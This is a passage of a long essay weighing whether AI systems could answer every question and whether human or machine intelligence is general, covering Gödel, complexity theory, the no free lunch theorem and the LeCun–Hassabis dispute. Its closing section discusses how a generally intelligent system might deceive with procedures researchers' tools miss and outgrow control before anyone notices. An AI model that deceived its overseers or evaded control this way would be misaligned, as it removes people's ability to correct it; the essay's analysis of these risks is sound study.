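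Step 8 is therefore false if an answer only has to exist, or only has to be something a program could print. Making G more intelligent would not change this. An improved version, G2, might well answer the question about D, but the programmer could then write D2 to defeat G2. People have the same weakness if their reasoning also follows a program.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a related limit on proof. No set of axioms that a program could list can prove every true statement of arithmetic without also proving false ones. Nobody can prove Hutter's method correct within the proof system it searches, because such a proof would show that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

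Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argued that people escape the limit Gödel's theorem places on machines with fixed rules, because people can see that their own rules are consistent, which such machines cannot. Aaronson summarises the usual replies. Mathematicians, including the logician Gottlob Frege, have been wrong about consistency. And if a machine may also make occasional mistakes, the theorem no longer rules out that it could match people.

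Deutsch accepts that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, he denied that this would stop anyone from understanding the world. If a law of physics included an undecidable function, physicists could write the function as f(x) and study its properties, even though they couldn't calculate its values. That may be right, but it supports only the claim that people can explain everything, which is weaker than the claim that they can answer every question.

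### Missing evidence and chaotic systems

Other questions, such as the one about the baker's sneeze, have answers that no program can work out because the information is missing. Better instruments can make some of these questions answerable. In 1900, for example, nobody could have learned about a person's ancestry from the DNA in an old bone. But some evidence is probably lost for good.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A question about rain on one street a year from now may have a definite answer that nobody could work out today.

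Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible because it would require a mathematical model of the human brain, a system too complex for anyone to model well enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that the task is extremely difficult with existing mathematics, and that they offer no proof of impossibility like the one for the halting problem. He also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model of the brain or of the world, because people get by with imperfect models. This seems to answer the argument against AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI could answer questions such as whether it will rain on a date far in advance. Rapaport is defending machines that cope about as well as people do, and people can't forecast that either.

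### When the answer costs too much

Many questions are out of reach only because answering them would take too much computation. A chess position has a finite number of possible continuations, so a program could in principle find the best move by examining them all, but there are far too many to examine in practice. Deutsch told Patel that many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

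Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while checking every string of n bits takes 2^n steps. When n is 1,000, the multiplication takes about a million steps and the search takes about 10^301. Aaronson compares such gaps to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He thinks gaps this large are differences in quality as well as quantity.

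Theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially. As Aaronson acknowledges, a method that took n^10,000 steps would count as efficient but be useless. In practice, though, the label has usually been a good guide.

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof with at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by trying every possibility, but for n = 1,000 the search would still be running long after the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation. Gödel noted that nobody had ruled out a much faster method. If one existed, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

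His question became the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson likens a yes answer to everyone who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one. Nearly all theorists expect the answer to be no. The problem was still open on 3 December 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. The week before, Aaronson had written on his blog that he felt a proof that P and NP differ was not far off.

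If P and NP differ, any system, however intelligent, will be too slow on some problems whose answers are easy to check. If they are equal, Levin's search already finds those answers efficiently, according to Chedid, although its constant factor could still make it too slow to be useful.

Neither result would settle whether a particular question is out of reach, because P versus NP is about methods that work for every case. As Rapaport notes, people can tell whether some programs halt and can solve some travelling salesman problems. An automated theorem prover proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, although nobody has an efficient method for finding proofs in general. Complexity theory therefore gives strong reasons to doubt that any system can answer everything in practice, but it doesn't show that any particular famous problem, or writing good poems, is beyond machines.

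### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch thinks that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can grasp any explanation that another kind of mind could. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he uses "thinking" to mean processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinkers do this in fundamentally the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses. Since any universal computer can also emulate any other, he concludes that human brains can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

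On this view, an AGI would be the opposite of a narrow program. Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could choose instead to lose, play for the most interesting position or invent a new game. He thinks that adding more fixed functions to a program will never give it this kind of freedom. Clifford Siskin reports in *Knowledge Creation and AI* that Deutsch said in a talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

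His views therefore only partly help someone who defends the bold part of the reply, because he supports something like step 8 for explanations but not the idea that better versions of current systems will become general intelligences. His description of progress also fits chess programs better than language models, which improved partly because developers trained them on a much wider range of text. He could reply that people still chose the training objective. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said he would be convinced by a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably falls short of this, since the problem was already famous and a mathematician guided the approach.

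The weakest part of Deutsch's argument is the move from computation to explanation. A person could run the program of a cleverer mind, even with pencil and paper, without understanding its theories. Patel raised a more practical objection. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, they could learn to. He attributed the difference to culture and interest, which he compared to software. This makes his theory difficult to test, because a lack of interest could explain almost any failure.

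Patel also asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch said that no experiment could prove his view wrong. He defended it by arguing that anyone who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. Without an explanation, he said, someone could just as well claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. This is a good reason not to assume that a particular problem is insoluble, but it doesn't show that all problems are soluble.

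### Could every mind be closed to some truths?

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky think there may well be truths that people can never grasp. Fodor argued in 1983 that every mind has some built-in structure, since things without any, such as bricks, don't learn. He found it hard to see how a mind could have structure without limits on what it can believe.

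Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, compares minds to bodies. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. He thinks mental abilities work the same way, and that a mind with no limits would have no abilities. Rats can't learn to run a maze based on prime numbers because they lack the concept. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A mystery for people need not be one for another species or for a "differently structured intelligence".

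In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defined the idea more exactly. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could never understand atoms, though it might still notice that something about matter needed explaining. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds are closed to that property. If he is right, the question of how the brain produces consciousness has a correct answer that people can never find. He admits that the long failure to find it is suggestive but far from conclusive.

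In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) accepts that human minds have limits but denies that any truths must therefore be out of reach. One creature might locate a point by two coordinates, and another by zooming in through smaller and smaller squares. Even if neither can use the other's method, both can find the same point with the same precision. Similarly, people may lack some ways of representing the world and still be able to represent everything in it.

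Vlerick also objects that people think with the help of writing, mathematics, instruments and each other's work. These can extend what the mind can do, just as aeroplanes let people fly. McGinn might answer that such tools only add speed and memory, but Vlerick thinks they also change how people reason. Kant thought that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute, but Einstein, with the help of mathematics, replaced that picture with relativity. Vlerick concludes only that nobody can establish closure just by pointing out that the mind has limits, and he doesn't claim that people can understand everything.

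Chomsky replies to Deutsch that the search for better explanations may well be infinite, but that infinite does not mean limitless. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include the sentences of Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from endless progress that nothing is out of reach, but it doesn't show that human thought leaves anything out. An English speaker can usually translate a Greek sentence, which is close to Vlerick's point about the two ways of locating a place. Nobody seems to have a way to tell whether the truths people haven't grasped only need something like translation or are beyond people in the way that prime-number mazes are beyond rats.

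This dispute gives little support to the idea that AI is a calculator and people are poets. If the structure of every mind limits which questions it can answer, people have such limits too, and an AI system with a different structure might easily answer some questions that people can't. Unlike a brain, a computer can also run a completely different program when the first one fails. Its current limits therefore need not be permanent, but a person or the system itself would still have to find the better program.

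## Is human intelligence general?

People who defend step 7, the claim that an AI system is or could become a general intelligence, usually cite humans as proof that general intelligence is possible. Some AI researchers reject this example because they think people are specialists who mistake the tasks they can imagine for all the tasks there are.

Whether human intelligence is general matters more for step 8 than for poetry. If people are specialists, a machine wouldn't need to be general to write a poem, since people have always written them. But people would then be poor evidence that any intelligence could answer every question, because even they could learn only a small range of things.

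### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He thought that people used the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". His example, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was chess. He said "we suck" at it because a strong player has to explore a branching tree of moves and replies, and people don't have enough memory to explore much of it. He added that robots still couldn't do what any cat can do.

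Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he called brains "extremely general". He argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he described human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) as "approximate Turing Machines". He added that Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but it is amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

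Chess seems a weak example for both of them. A decathlete who loses a race to a sprinter may still be the better all-round athlete, so losing to a chess engine doesn't show that people lack generality. And people invented chess to suit human minds, so it isn't very surprising that they can play it. The 747 is better evidence for Hassabis's view, because nobody designed the laws of aerodynamics to be easy for people to learn.

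### General and universal intelligence

The idea of universal intelligence comes from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who also designed the method for well-defined problems. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything a program could simulate that gives an agent observations and rewards, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess. The agent's score is

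Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The sum covers every computable environment but gives simpler ones more weight. An environment with a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. No program can calculate K in every case, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score.

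LeCun and three co-authors set out his position more fully two months after the podcast, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confuse universal intelligence with the general intelligence Hassabis described, because they think people have neither. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines and consider the question irrelevant. They argue that a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

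They seem right about Turing machines. A lookup table of 2,027 rules can run any program if it has enough outside memory, so this ability is poor evidence of general intelligence. Running a program is also different from learning a skill. Hassabis could reply that a universal machine can also run any learning program, but somebody still has to find a program that learns quickly enough to be useful. His stronger evidence is the list of things people have learned to do.

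### How many possible tasks are there?

LeCun's argument about possible problems starts with a count. Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients on the basis of ten symptoms, each of which is present or absent. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of symptoms. A complete policy gives a yes or no for each combination, so the number of possible policies is

2^1024 ≈ 1.8 × 10^308

Mathematicians call each such policy a function, and n yes-or-no inputs allow 2^(2^n) functions. In an earlier interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Yann LeCun applied this formula to the million or so nerve fibres that leave one eye. If each fibre is active or inactive, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, and the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them. He concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

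The count is right, but it applies to every possible machine as well as to people. In the example with ten symptoms, any single policy is easy to follow because its table of 1,024 answers fits on a sheet of paper. With a million inputs, the table would need about 10^301,030 entries, too many to store even with one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So no physical system can compute more than a tiny fraction of these functions. This is a good argument against universal competence, but it doesn't show that people are more specialised than an AI system would be.

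Yampolskiy (2020) quotes a better example from LeCun in *Human ≠ AGI*. In it, somebody cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the million fibres, always in the same way. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points in the image. The shuffle would not harm a system without this built-in expectation.

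Yampolskiy also quotes evidence from François Chollet, an AI researcher who wrote a 2019 paper on measuring intelligence. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do much worse, and are beaten by the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost the same, so this is good evidence that human skill at the first depends on something more specific than a general ability to solve problems.

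Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. A single counterexample would therefore show that people are not general, and he offers several tasks that narrow AI systems had already done, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing or telling whether someone smokes from a picture of their retina. But he is describing people without computers, and a person with a computer can train a program to read retinas. A programmer could probably also undo LeCun's shuffle by writing a program to work out which fibres belong next to each other, since neighbouring points in an image tend to be similar in brightness.

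How general human intelligence is therefore depends a lot on whether people's tools count. It seems reasonable to count tools that people invented themselves when asking what human intelligence can achieve. But LeCun and Yampolskiy have a strong case that human intelligence is not general if we only consider what a brain can learn directly.

### The no free lunch theorem

The no free lunch theorem is the usual mathematical argument against general intelligence. For example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions that give each combination an output of 0 or 1. A learner sees the outputs for seven combinations and has to guess the eighth.

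Suppose that all seven outputs were 1. Exactly two of the 256 functions fit them, one whose eighth output is 1 and one whose eighth output is 0. Most people would guess 1, which is right for the first function and wrong for the second. Each of the other 127 possible sets of seven outputs also fits exactly two functions, and any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Every learner therefore gets the eighth output right for exactly 128 of the 256 functions, whether it follows the obvious pattern or always guesses against it.

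The general result dates from the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer with proving that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two possible outputs.

Yampolskiy suggests that an AI system could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. This doesn't work, because the system needs a rule for choosing, and the rule and the algorithms together make up one learner. In the small case, that learner would still be right for 128 of the 256 functions.

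### Why learning works anyway

The theorem gives equal weight to every function, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data. Of all 1,024-bit strings, such as the doctor's possible policies, at most one in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Almost all functions are therefore close to random, and nobody could learn them from examples. Real data are very different. In most of the datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tested, small networks could compress the correct answers to well below the length that random answers would need.

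They also tested whether a learner built for one field could work in another. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements into images, then trained computer vision networks on them. The networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove that they would do better than chance on new cases. GPT-3, an early language model, assigned higher probabilities to continuations of number sequences that short formulas could produce, and even untrained versions of such models favored simple sequences to some degree. The researchers conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity can handle a wide range of real problems.

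One possible objection is that people chose these datasets. LeCun compares what people fail to notice to the heat in a gas. A few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, describe the gas for most purposes, and physicists treat the detailed motion of the molecules as disorder. LeCun thinks this motion might have strong structure that people aren't wired to perceive. If so, the data people collect would be a biased sample of the patterns in the world. But most people who want a general intelligence want it for problems people recognise, so this bias doesn't matter much to them.

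Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued about the same theorem in 2017. Chollet had published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. He wrote that there was "no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the no free lunch theorem proved it. He argued that all known intelligent systems are highly specialised, as an octopus is in being an octopus and a human in being human.

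Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem is about a world without patterns, and we don't live in one. He explained this with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, an old rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. Yudkowsky compares it with a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%. The fixed rule is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well with that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also adapts to any other bias. With a fair coin, its estimate soon settles near 50%, so its flexibility makes its predictions only slightly less accurate.

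A person is more general still. If the sequence is HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule will eventually give heads a probability of about a third on every toss, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss with almost complete certainty. Solomonoff induction is at the top of Yudkowsky's ranking. It considers every pattern that a program could produce and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run it, but it shows that one learner can be more general than another without being best at everything.

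This seems to be a convincing answer to the theorem, but it leaves open how general people are. The two writers relied on examples to argue about that. Chollet suggested that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not even learn to use the eight limbs, because it comes with expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky replied that the parts of the brain that control movement might well be this limited, but he expected people at a console to learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. He also pointed out that people have walked on the Moon, where no octopus could go. The Moon is unlike anywhere humans evolved, but it has enough in common with the Earth for people to go on learning from experience there.

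Chollet later moved closer to this position on the theorem. In the 2019 paper, he wrote that the theorem assumes problems are uniformly distributed, but the tasks that matter in our universe are not. He still called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" and described generality as a spectrum.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues give evolution as the main reason to think that human intelligence is specialised. People find walking easy and chess hard because walking mattered for survival, although chess needs far less computation. They argue that calling people general means defining generality by what people can do and then using people as the model of it. They accept that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

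That range is hard to define. Nobody evolved to do algebra, fly a plane or read. LeCun and his co-authors could say that these skills reuse older ones, such as handling objects and following speech, and this is probably true. But if a few old abilities can be reused for algebra and aviation, those abilities are quite general. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which new skills people will fail to learn.

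The paper's other main argument is that dividing a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks shrinks the share for each toward zero. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that concentrates on one task to beat a system that covers many. For example, they think the AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also do our laundry. They compare general systems to species that can live in many places, which are rarely the best adapted to any of them.

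Dividing the energy this way makes sense only if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose ten tasks each take 100 units of training, but 90 of those units teach the same thing in every task. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units, while one generalist would need only 90 + 10 × 10 = 190. The paper acknowledges that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure, and warns that tasks can also interfere with each other. Researchers have to find out case by case which effect is stronger. General models overtook specialised ones in competition mathematics within a year, but chess engines still seem to be well ahead of general models at chess.

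The prediction is also hard to test because it has an exception. According to the paper, a general system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different problems to different parts of its network. Many large models do this by design, and some others seem to develop separate parts for arithmetic and grammar during training. So even if a general model beat every specialist, the result could be counted as evidence for specialisation.

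### Speed of learning as a measure

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything important, or only what people do. They object that no system could meet a definition that covers everything, and that definitions based on what people do aren't really general. They add that a definition based on what a system can already do would need an endless list of tests.

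They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. This has a clear advantage over counting the tasks a system can do, because it tests how the system copes with unfamiliar ones.

Learning speed is hard to measure, though, because it depends on what the learner already knows. LeCun told Fridman that the best methods of the time needed about 80 hours of play to reach a level in Atari video games that a person reaches in 15 minutes. By that measure, people learned 320 times faster. But those programs started from nothing, whereas the person had spent years learning how objects move. LeCun makes the same point, and thinks that machines need to learn a model of the world first. Chollet's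 definition of intelligence adjusts for the knowledge and experience that a system starts with.

The new goal is also surprisingly broad for a paper that argues against generality. A system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would count as AGI for most people who hope for it or fear it. The authors would object to calling it general because it would still fail at most of the functions in LeCun's count. They also exclude useless tasks but leave it to others to define usefulness.

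### Could a generalist build the specialists?

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, made a similar case on another podcast. He cited the no free lunch theorem, but acknowledged that it covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do. He thought a system could be as general as a human, or perhaps somewhat more so, but he didn't expect a single system to be able to fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

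In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, asks readers to imagine an AI that builds systems for folding proteins and managing traffic, rather than one that does those tasks itself. The skills needed for the tasks have almost nothing in common, but working out what kind of system would do a task, and then building it, takes similar skills each time. Byrnes imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years for each project. He isn't sure that von Neumann would succeed, but the idea doesn't seem outlandish to him.

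Byrnes uses "general" in the sense of "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows for exceptions, unlike a general proof. If a general intelligence in his sense didn't know how to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would start reading textbooks and try to invent it.

This answers much of the case for specialists, because it accepts that specialised systems do most tasks better. People can't predict a protein's shape by thinking about it, but they built AlphaFold to do it. Current AI systems do something similar on a small scale when they write a program to add long numbers or direct a robot controller that someone else trained. But they mostly use or write fairly simple tools, and inventing something like AlphaFold would be much better evidence of the ability Byrnes describes.

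Goldfeder and colleagues would also combine specialists into larger systems, but they want engineers to design how the parts work together, whereas Byrnes expects an AI to do it. This disagreement probably matters more than whether one network can both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

### Which disagreements are about words?

Much of the quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Both would say that people are not general if the word means able to do well at every computable task, but are general if it means able to learn a very wide range of the things that people care about. Hassabis grants that finite systems must specialise, and LeCun has said that people are "general of all the things that we can apprehend". The dispute between Goldfeder and colleagues and Chollet is even more clearly about the word, since Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition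 is most similar to Chollet's but object to his calling it general.

They reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field, and that researchers who treat human intelligence as the model of generality may aim too low by trying to copy it. This is a fair point about research priorities, but it isn't evidence about what any machine can learn.

Other disagreements are factual, such as whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun has long said they can't, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that he and Hassabis had both told audiences at Davos that language models were not a path to it. Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI. On this question, the two men's views were closer to each other than to those of many of their colleagues.

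One of LeCun's reasons is that errors accumulate as a language model writes. He uses the same formula that Balter and colleagues use for multiplication, but applies it to tokens. At an error rate of 1% per token, only about one in 150 answers of 500 tokens would be free of errors. The formula is correct if errors are independent and the model never corrects them, but the error rate can be very small. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 out of 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers right, which implies an error in roughly one digit in 20,000 under the formula's assumptions. Newer models can also notice a mistake and go back. The argument therefore now seems a weak reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks, but LeCun's claim that they lack a good model of the physical world doesn't depend on it.

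Their statements on timing are also compatible, though they sound far apart. In December 2025 LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". According to The Decoder, Hassabis said at Google's 2026 developer conference that AGI was possible within five years. Both statements would hold if AGI arrived in four years, though the two men might still disagree about whether to call it general.

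## Do general-purpose systems differ from narrow tools in kind or in degree?

People who call AI a calculator usually think it differs from a poet in kind. Some people who worry about advanced AI also think general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks, but they expect a machine to acquire it one day. Others think ability increases by degrees from a chess engine to a person. If there is a threshold, safety researchers may learn little about systems above it from experiments on systems below it.

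### The case for a threshold

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, made one of the fullest cases for a threshold. He starts with two analogies. A machine that falls just short of computational universality can't run some programs that every universal machine can, so at least one important ability is all-or-nothing. And in probability theory, a few simple requirements for reasoning consistently under uncertainty lead to a single set of rules, and he suggests there may also be only one way to be generally intelligent.

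He then offers two arguments about minds. The first is that people can imagine any mathematical object and group many objects into a new one. For example, a chess player groups moves into a strategy, and an economist treats a mass of traders as a market. Ruthenis thinks mathematics can describe everything in the world, and concludes that people can in principle understand any of it, using pen and paper to make up for their poor memories.

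The second argument is that every mind is smaller than the world around it and has to rely on simplified models, which follow different rules at each level of detail. A ball doesn't behave like the particles inside it, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with the rules of grammar. A mind can't know in advance which rules it will meet, so it needs a way to learn any of them. This seems to show that a broad ability to learn is useful, but not to rule out partial forms of that ability. An animal could do quite well if it could learn only some kinds of rules.

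On this account, general intelligence has two parts, one that builds new abstractions and one that makes plans with them. An animal that finds a strange fruit learns what it is and whether it is good at the same time, by tasting it, but a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out a strategy before playing. Ruthenis thinks this ability to use a new concept without trial and error is what sets people apart from other animals.

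### Do language models only recombine what they know?

In 2023 Ruthenis placed language models below the threshold. Suppose someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks it to solve a small equation. The model has probably never seen that string used as a variable, but it can still give the right answer. Ruthenis accepts that this is learning of a sort, but thinks it is very limited because the model already has a procedure for solving equations and only substitutes a new variable name.

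Ruthenis suggested that language models do everything this way. He pictured a tree of procedures that become more abstract towards the top, where there might be something like "do mathematical reasoning". In his account, training builds the tree, and the model can't add to it while it runs. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and practised skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Ruthenis thought language models had a vast amount of the first and none of the second.

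He admitted that this is hard to test. A model may play a new game well only because the game is similar to two it can already play. He also conceded that a large enough collection of procedures would amount to general intelligence, though he thought this might be an extremely inefficient way to get there. That concession makes the difference look more like one of degree.

Ruthenis therefore relied partly on his impression of the models' output. Their ideas seemed "stale" to him and less creative than an average person's. He noted that the models had made no scientific breakthroughs.

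The 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP show that this is no longer true, even though a mathematician guided the approach to the first. An average person could not have contributed to either.

It is less clear what the proofs mean for the threshold. Ruthenis had discussed a test in which researchers train a system on everything known up to a certain date and then ask it for later discoveries. If people made those discoveries soon afterwards, combining known ideas might be enough. If they took 80 years, success would require chains of new abstractions, but most people would fail that version too. The 2026 proofs are hard to place on this scale because nobody knows how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for so long that any proof combining known ideas must be far from obvious. But the proof is also extremely long, so it could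 combine many known ideas. The proofs would be better evidence of new abstractions if mathematicians began to use concepts from them elsewhere.

The results therefore refute the claim that language models produce nothing new of any importance. Three explanations remain possible: the models have crossed a threshold since 2023, recombination goes much further than Ruthenis expected, or there is no threshold.

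Even as models improved in 2025, Ruthenis wrote in a September comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He still gave a probability of about 20% to a group of scenarios in which they transform the world or destroy humanity.

His predictions in *A Bear Case*, also from 2025, have had mixed results. He expected larger models, up to and including GPT-6, to bring higher benchmark scores but "nothing paradigm-shifting". That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, although he was writing about the effect of size, and developers have also given newer models much more training in solving problems. He expected such training to generalise little beyond areas where answers are easy to check. The proofs are consistent with this, because a computer can check a proof written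 in Lean.

### What a threshold would mean for alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. If Ruthenis is right about the threshold, methods that work on today's systems would fail on the systems that matter most. For example, researchers might learn to find the procedure a model uses to deceive people, but a system that can build new procedures could use one that the researchers' tools don't recognise. Similarly, training a model to reject harmful plans might cover only the kinds of harm its developers had thought of.

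Researchers might not notice when a system crossed the threshold. People had brains of the modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations, and Ruthenis thinks a newly general system might also take time to use its abilities. At first it would do most things in the old way, so experiments on it would mostly reveal how the old parts worked. By the time the new part directed most of the system's behaviour, the system might be too capable to control.

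Ruthenis also denies that developers could build a genius that works only in a safe field such as mathematics. Different fields of mathematics deal with very different objects, and inventing a new field means learning to work with abstractions nobody has used before. He thinks a system that could do this could also invent schemes and deceptions. He therefore rejects plans to hand alignment research to a safe, specialised AI. In his view, an AI without general intelligence would contribute nothing new, and one with it would be dangerous.

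One critic objected that people with a talent for mathematics don't always have a talent for manipulation. Ruthenis could answer that such mathematicians have the ability to manipulate but haven't developed it. The results of 2026 are harder for him to explain. If Claude is below the threshold, a system without general intelligence can contribute something new after all. If it is above the threshold, people already have a general system that they can study and retrain. He could say that Claude is above the threshold but is one of the weak early systems he described. His argument would then depend on his prediction that researchers would be unable to learn much from such systems, which nobody can fully test until stronger systems exist.

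### Replies to the threshold argument

Other critics attacked the analogy with universality because universality is very easy to achieve. Even a system with only eight simple rules can be universal, and engineers built universal computers decades ago. Programmers have since combined these computers with planning programs in many ways. One example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which plans with every possible model of its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI in full, and the workable approximations have brought far smaller gains than training large networks has.

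Ruthenis replied that universality is only a prerequisite for general intelligence, which also needs a planner that can use abstractions the system has made for itself. He added that if such a planner were simple and needed little data, researchers would have built one in the last century. This may be right, but it weakens his analogy. He had argued that general intelligence is all-or-nothing because universality is. If general intelligence depends mostly on the planner, he needs a separate reason to think that planners can't be partly general.

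One critic asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis said that much of the universe would be beyond human understanding, and that people would see octopuses, for example, do things that worked for reasons no human could follow. The critic replied that the universe was incomprehensible to people at first, and that they came to understand it through long, cumulative effort. Neither side's evidence is very strong. People may have had the same capacity to learn throughout that history, which would fit a threshold in the distant past. But the apparent lack of things beyond human understanding is also weak evidence for a threshold, because people might fail to notice such things.

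Critics also questioned the claim that language models have no fluid intelligence. One predicted that a good test would find a modest amount, which would then grow fairly steadily. A model can learn the rules of an invented game from its prompt, and some models can write a program, save it and use it again later. A system that saves a program this way has gained a new procedure, although its weights haven't changed. Ruthenis could say that it has only filled in the slots of a more abstract procedure for writing programs. But people also use old habits of thought to acquire new ones, so he would need to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to them.

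A compromise is possible, because steady improvement in one quantity can produce a sudden change in another. One reply to Ruthenis used a geometric series to show this. Suppose that each idea a system has leads, on average, to r further ideas. One idea then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas, counting the first. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, and 10 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the series never stops growing. There is a real threshold here, but an observer would see increasingly large gains before the system reached it.

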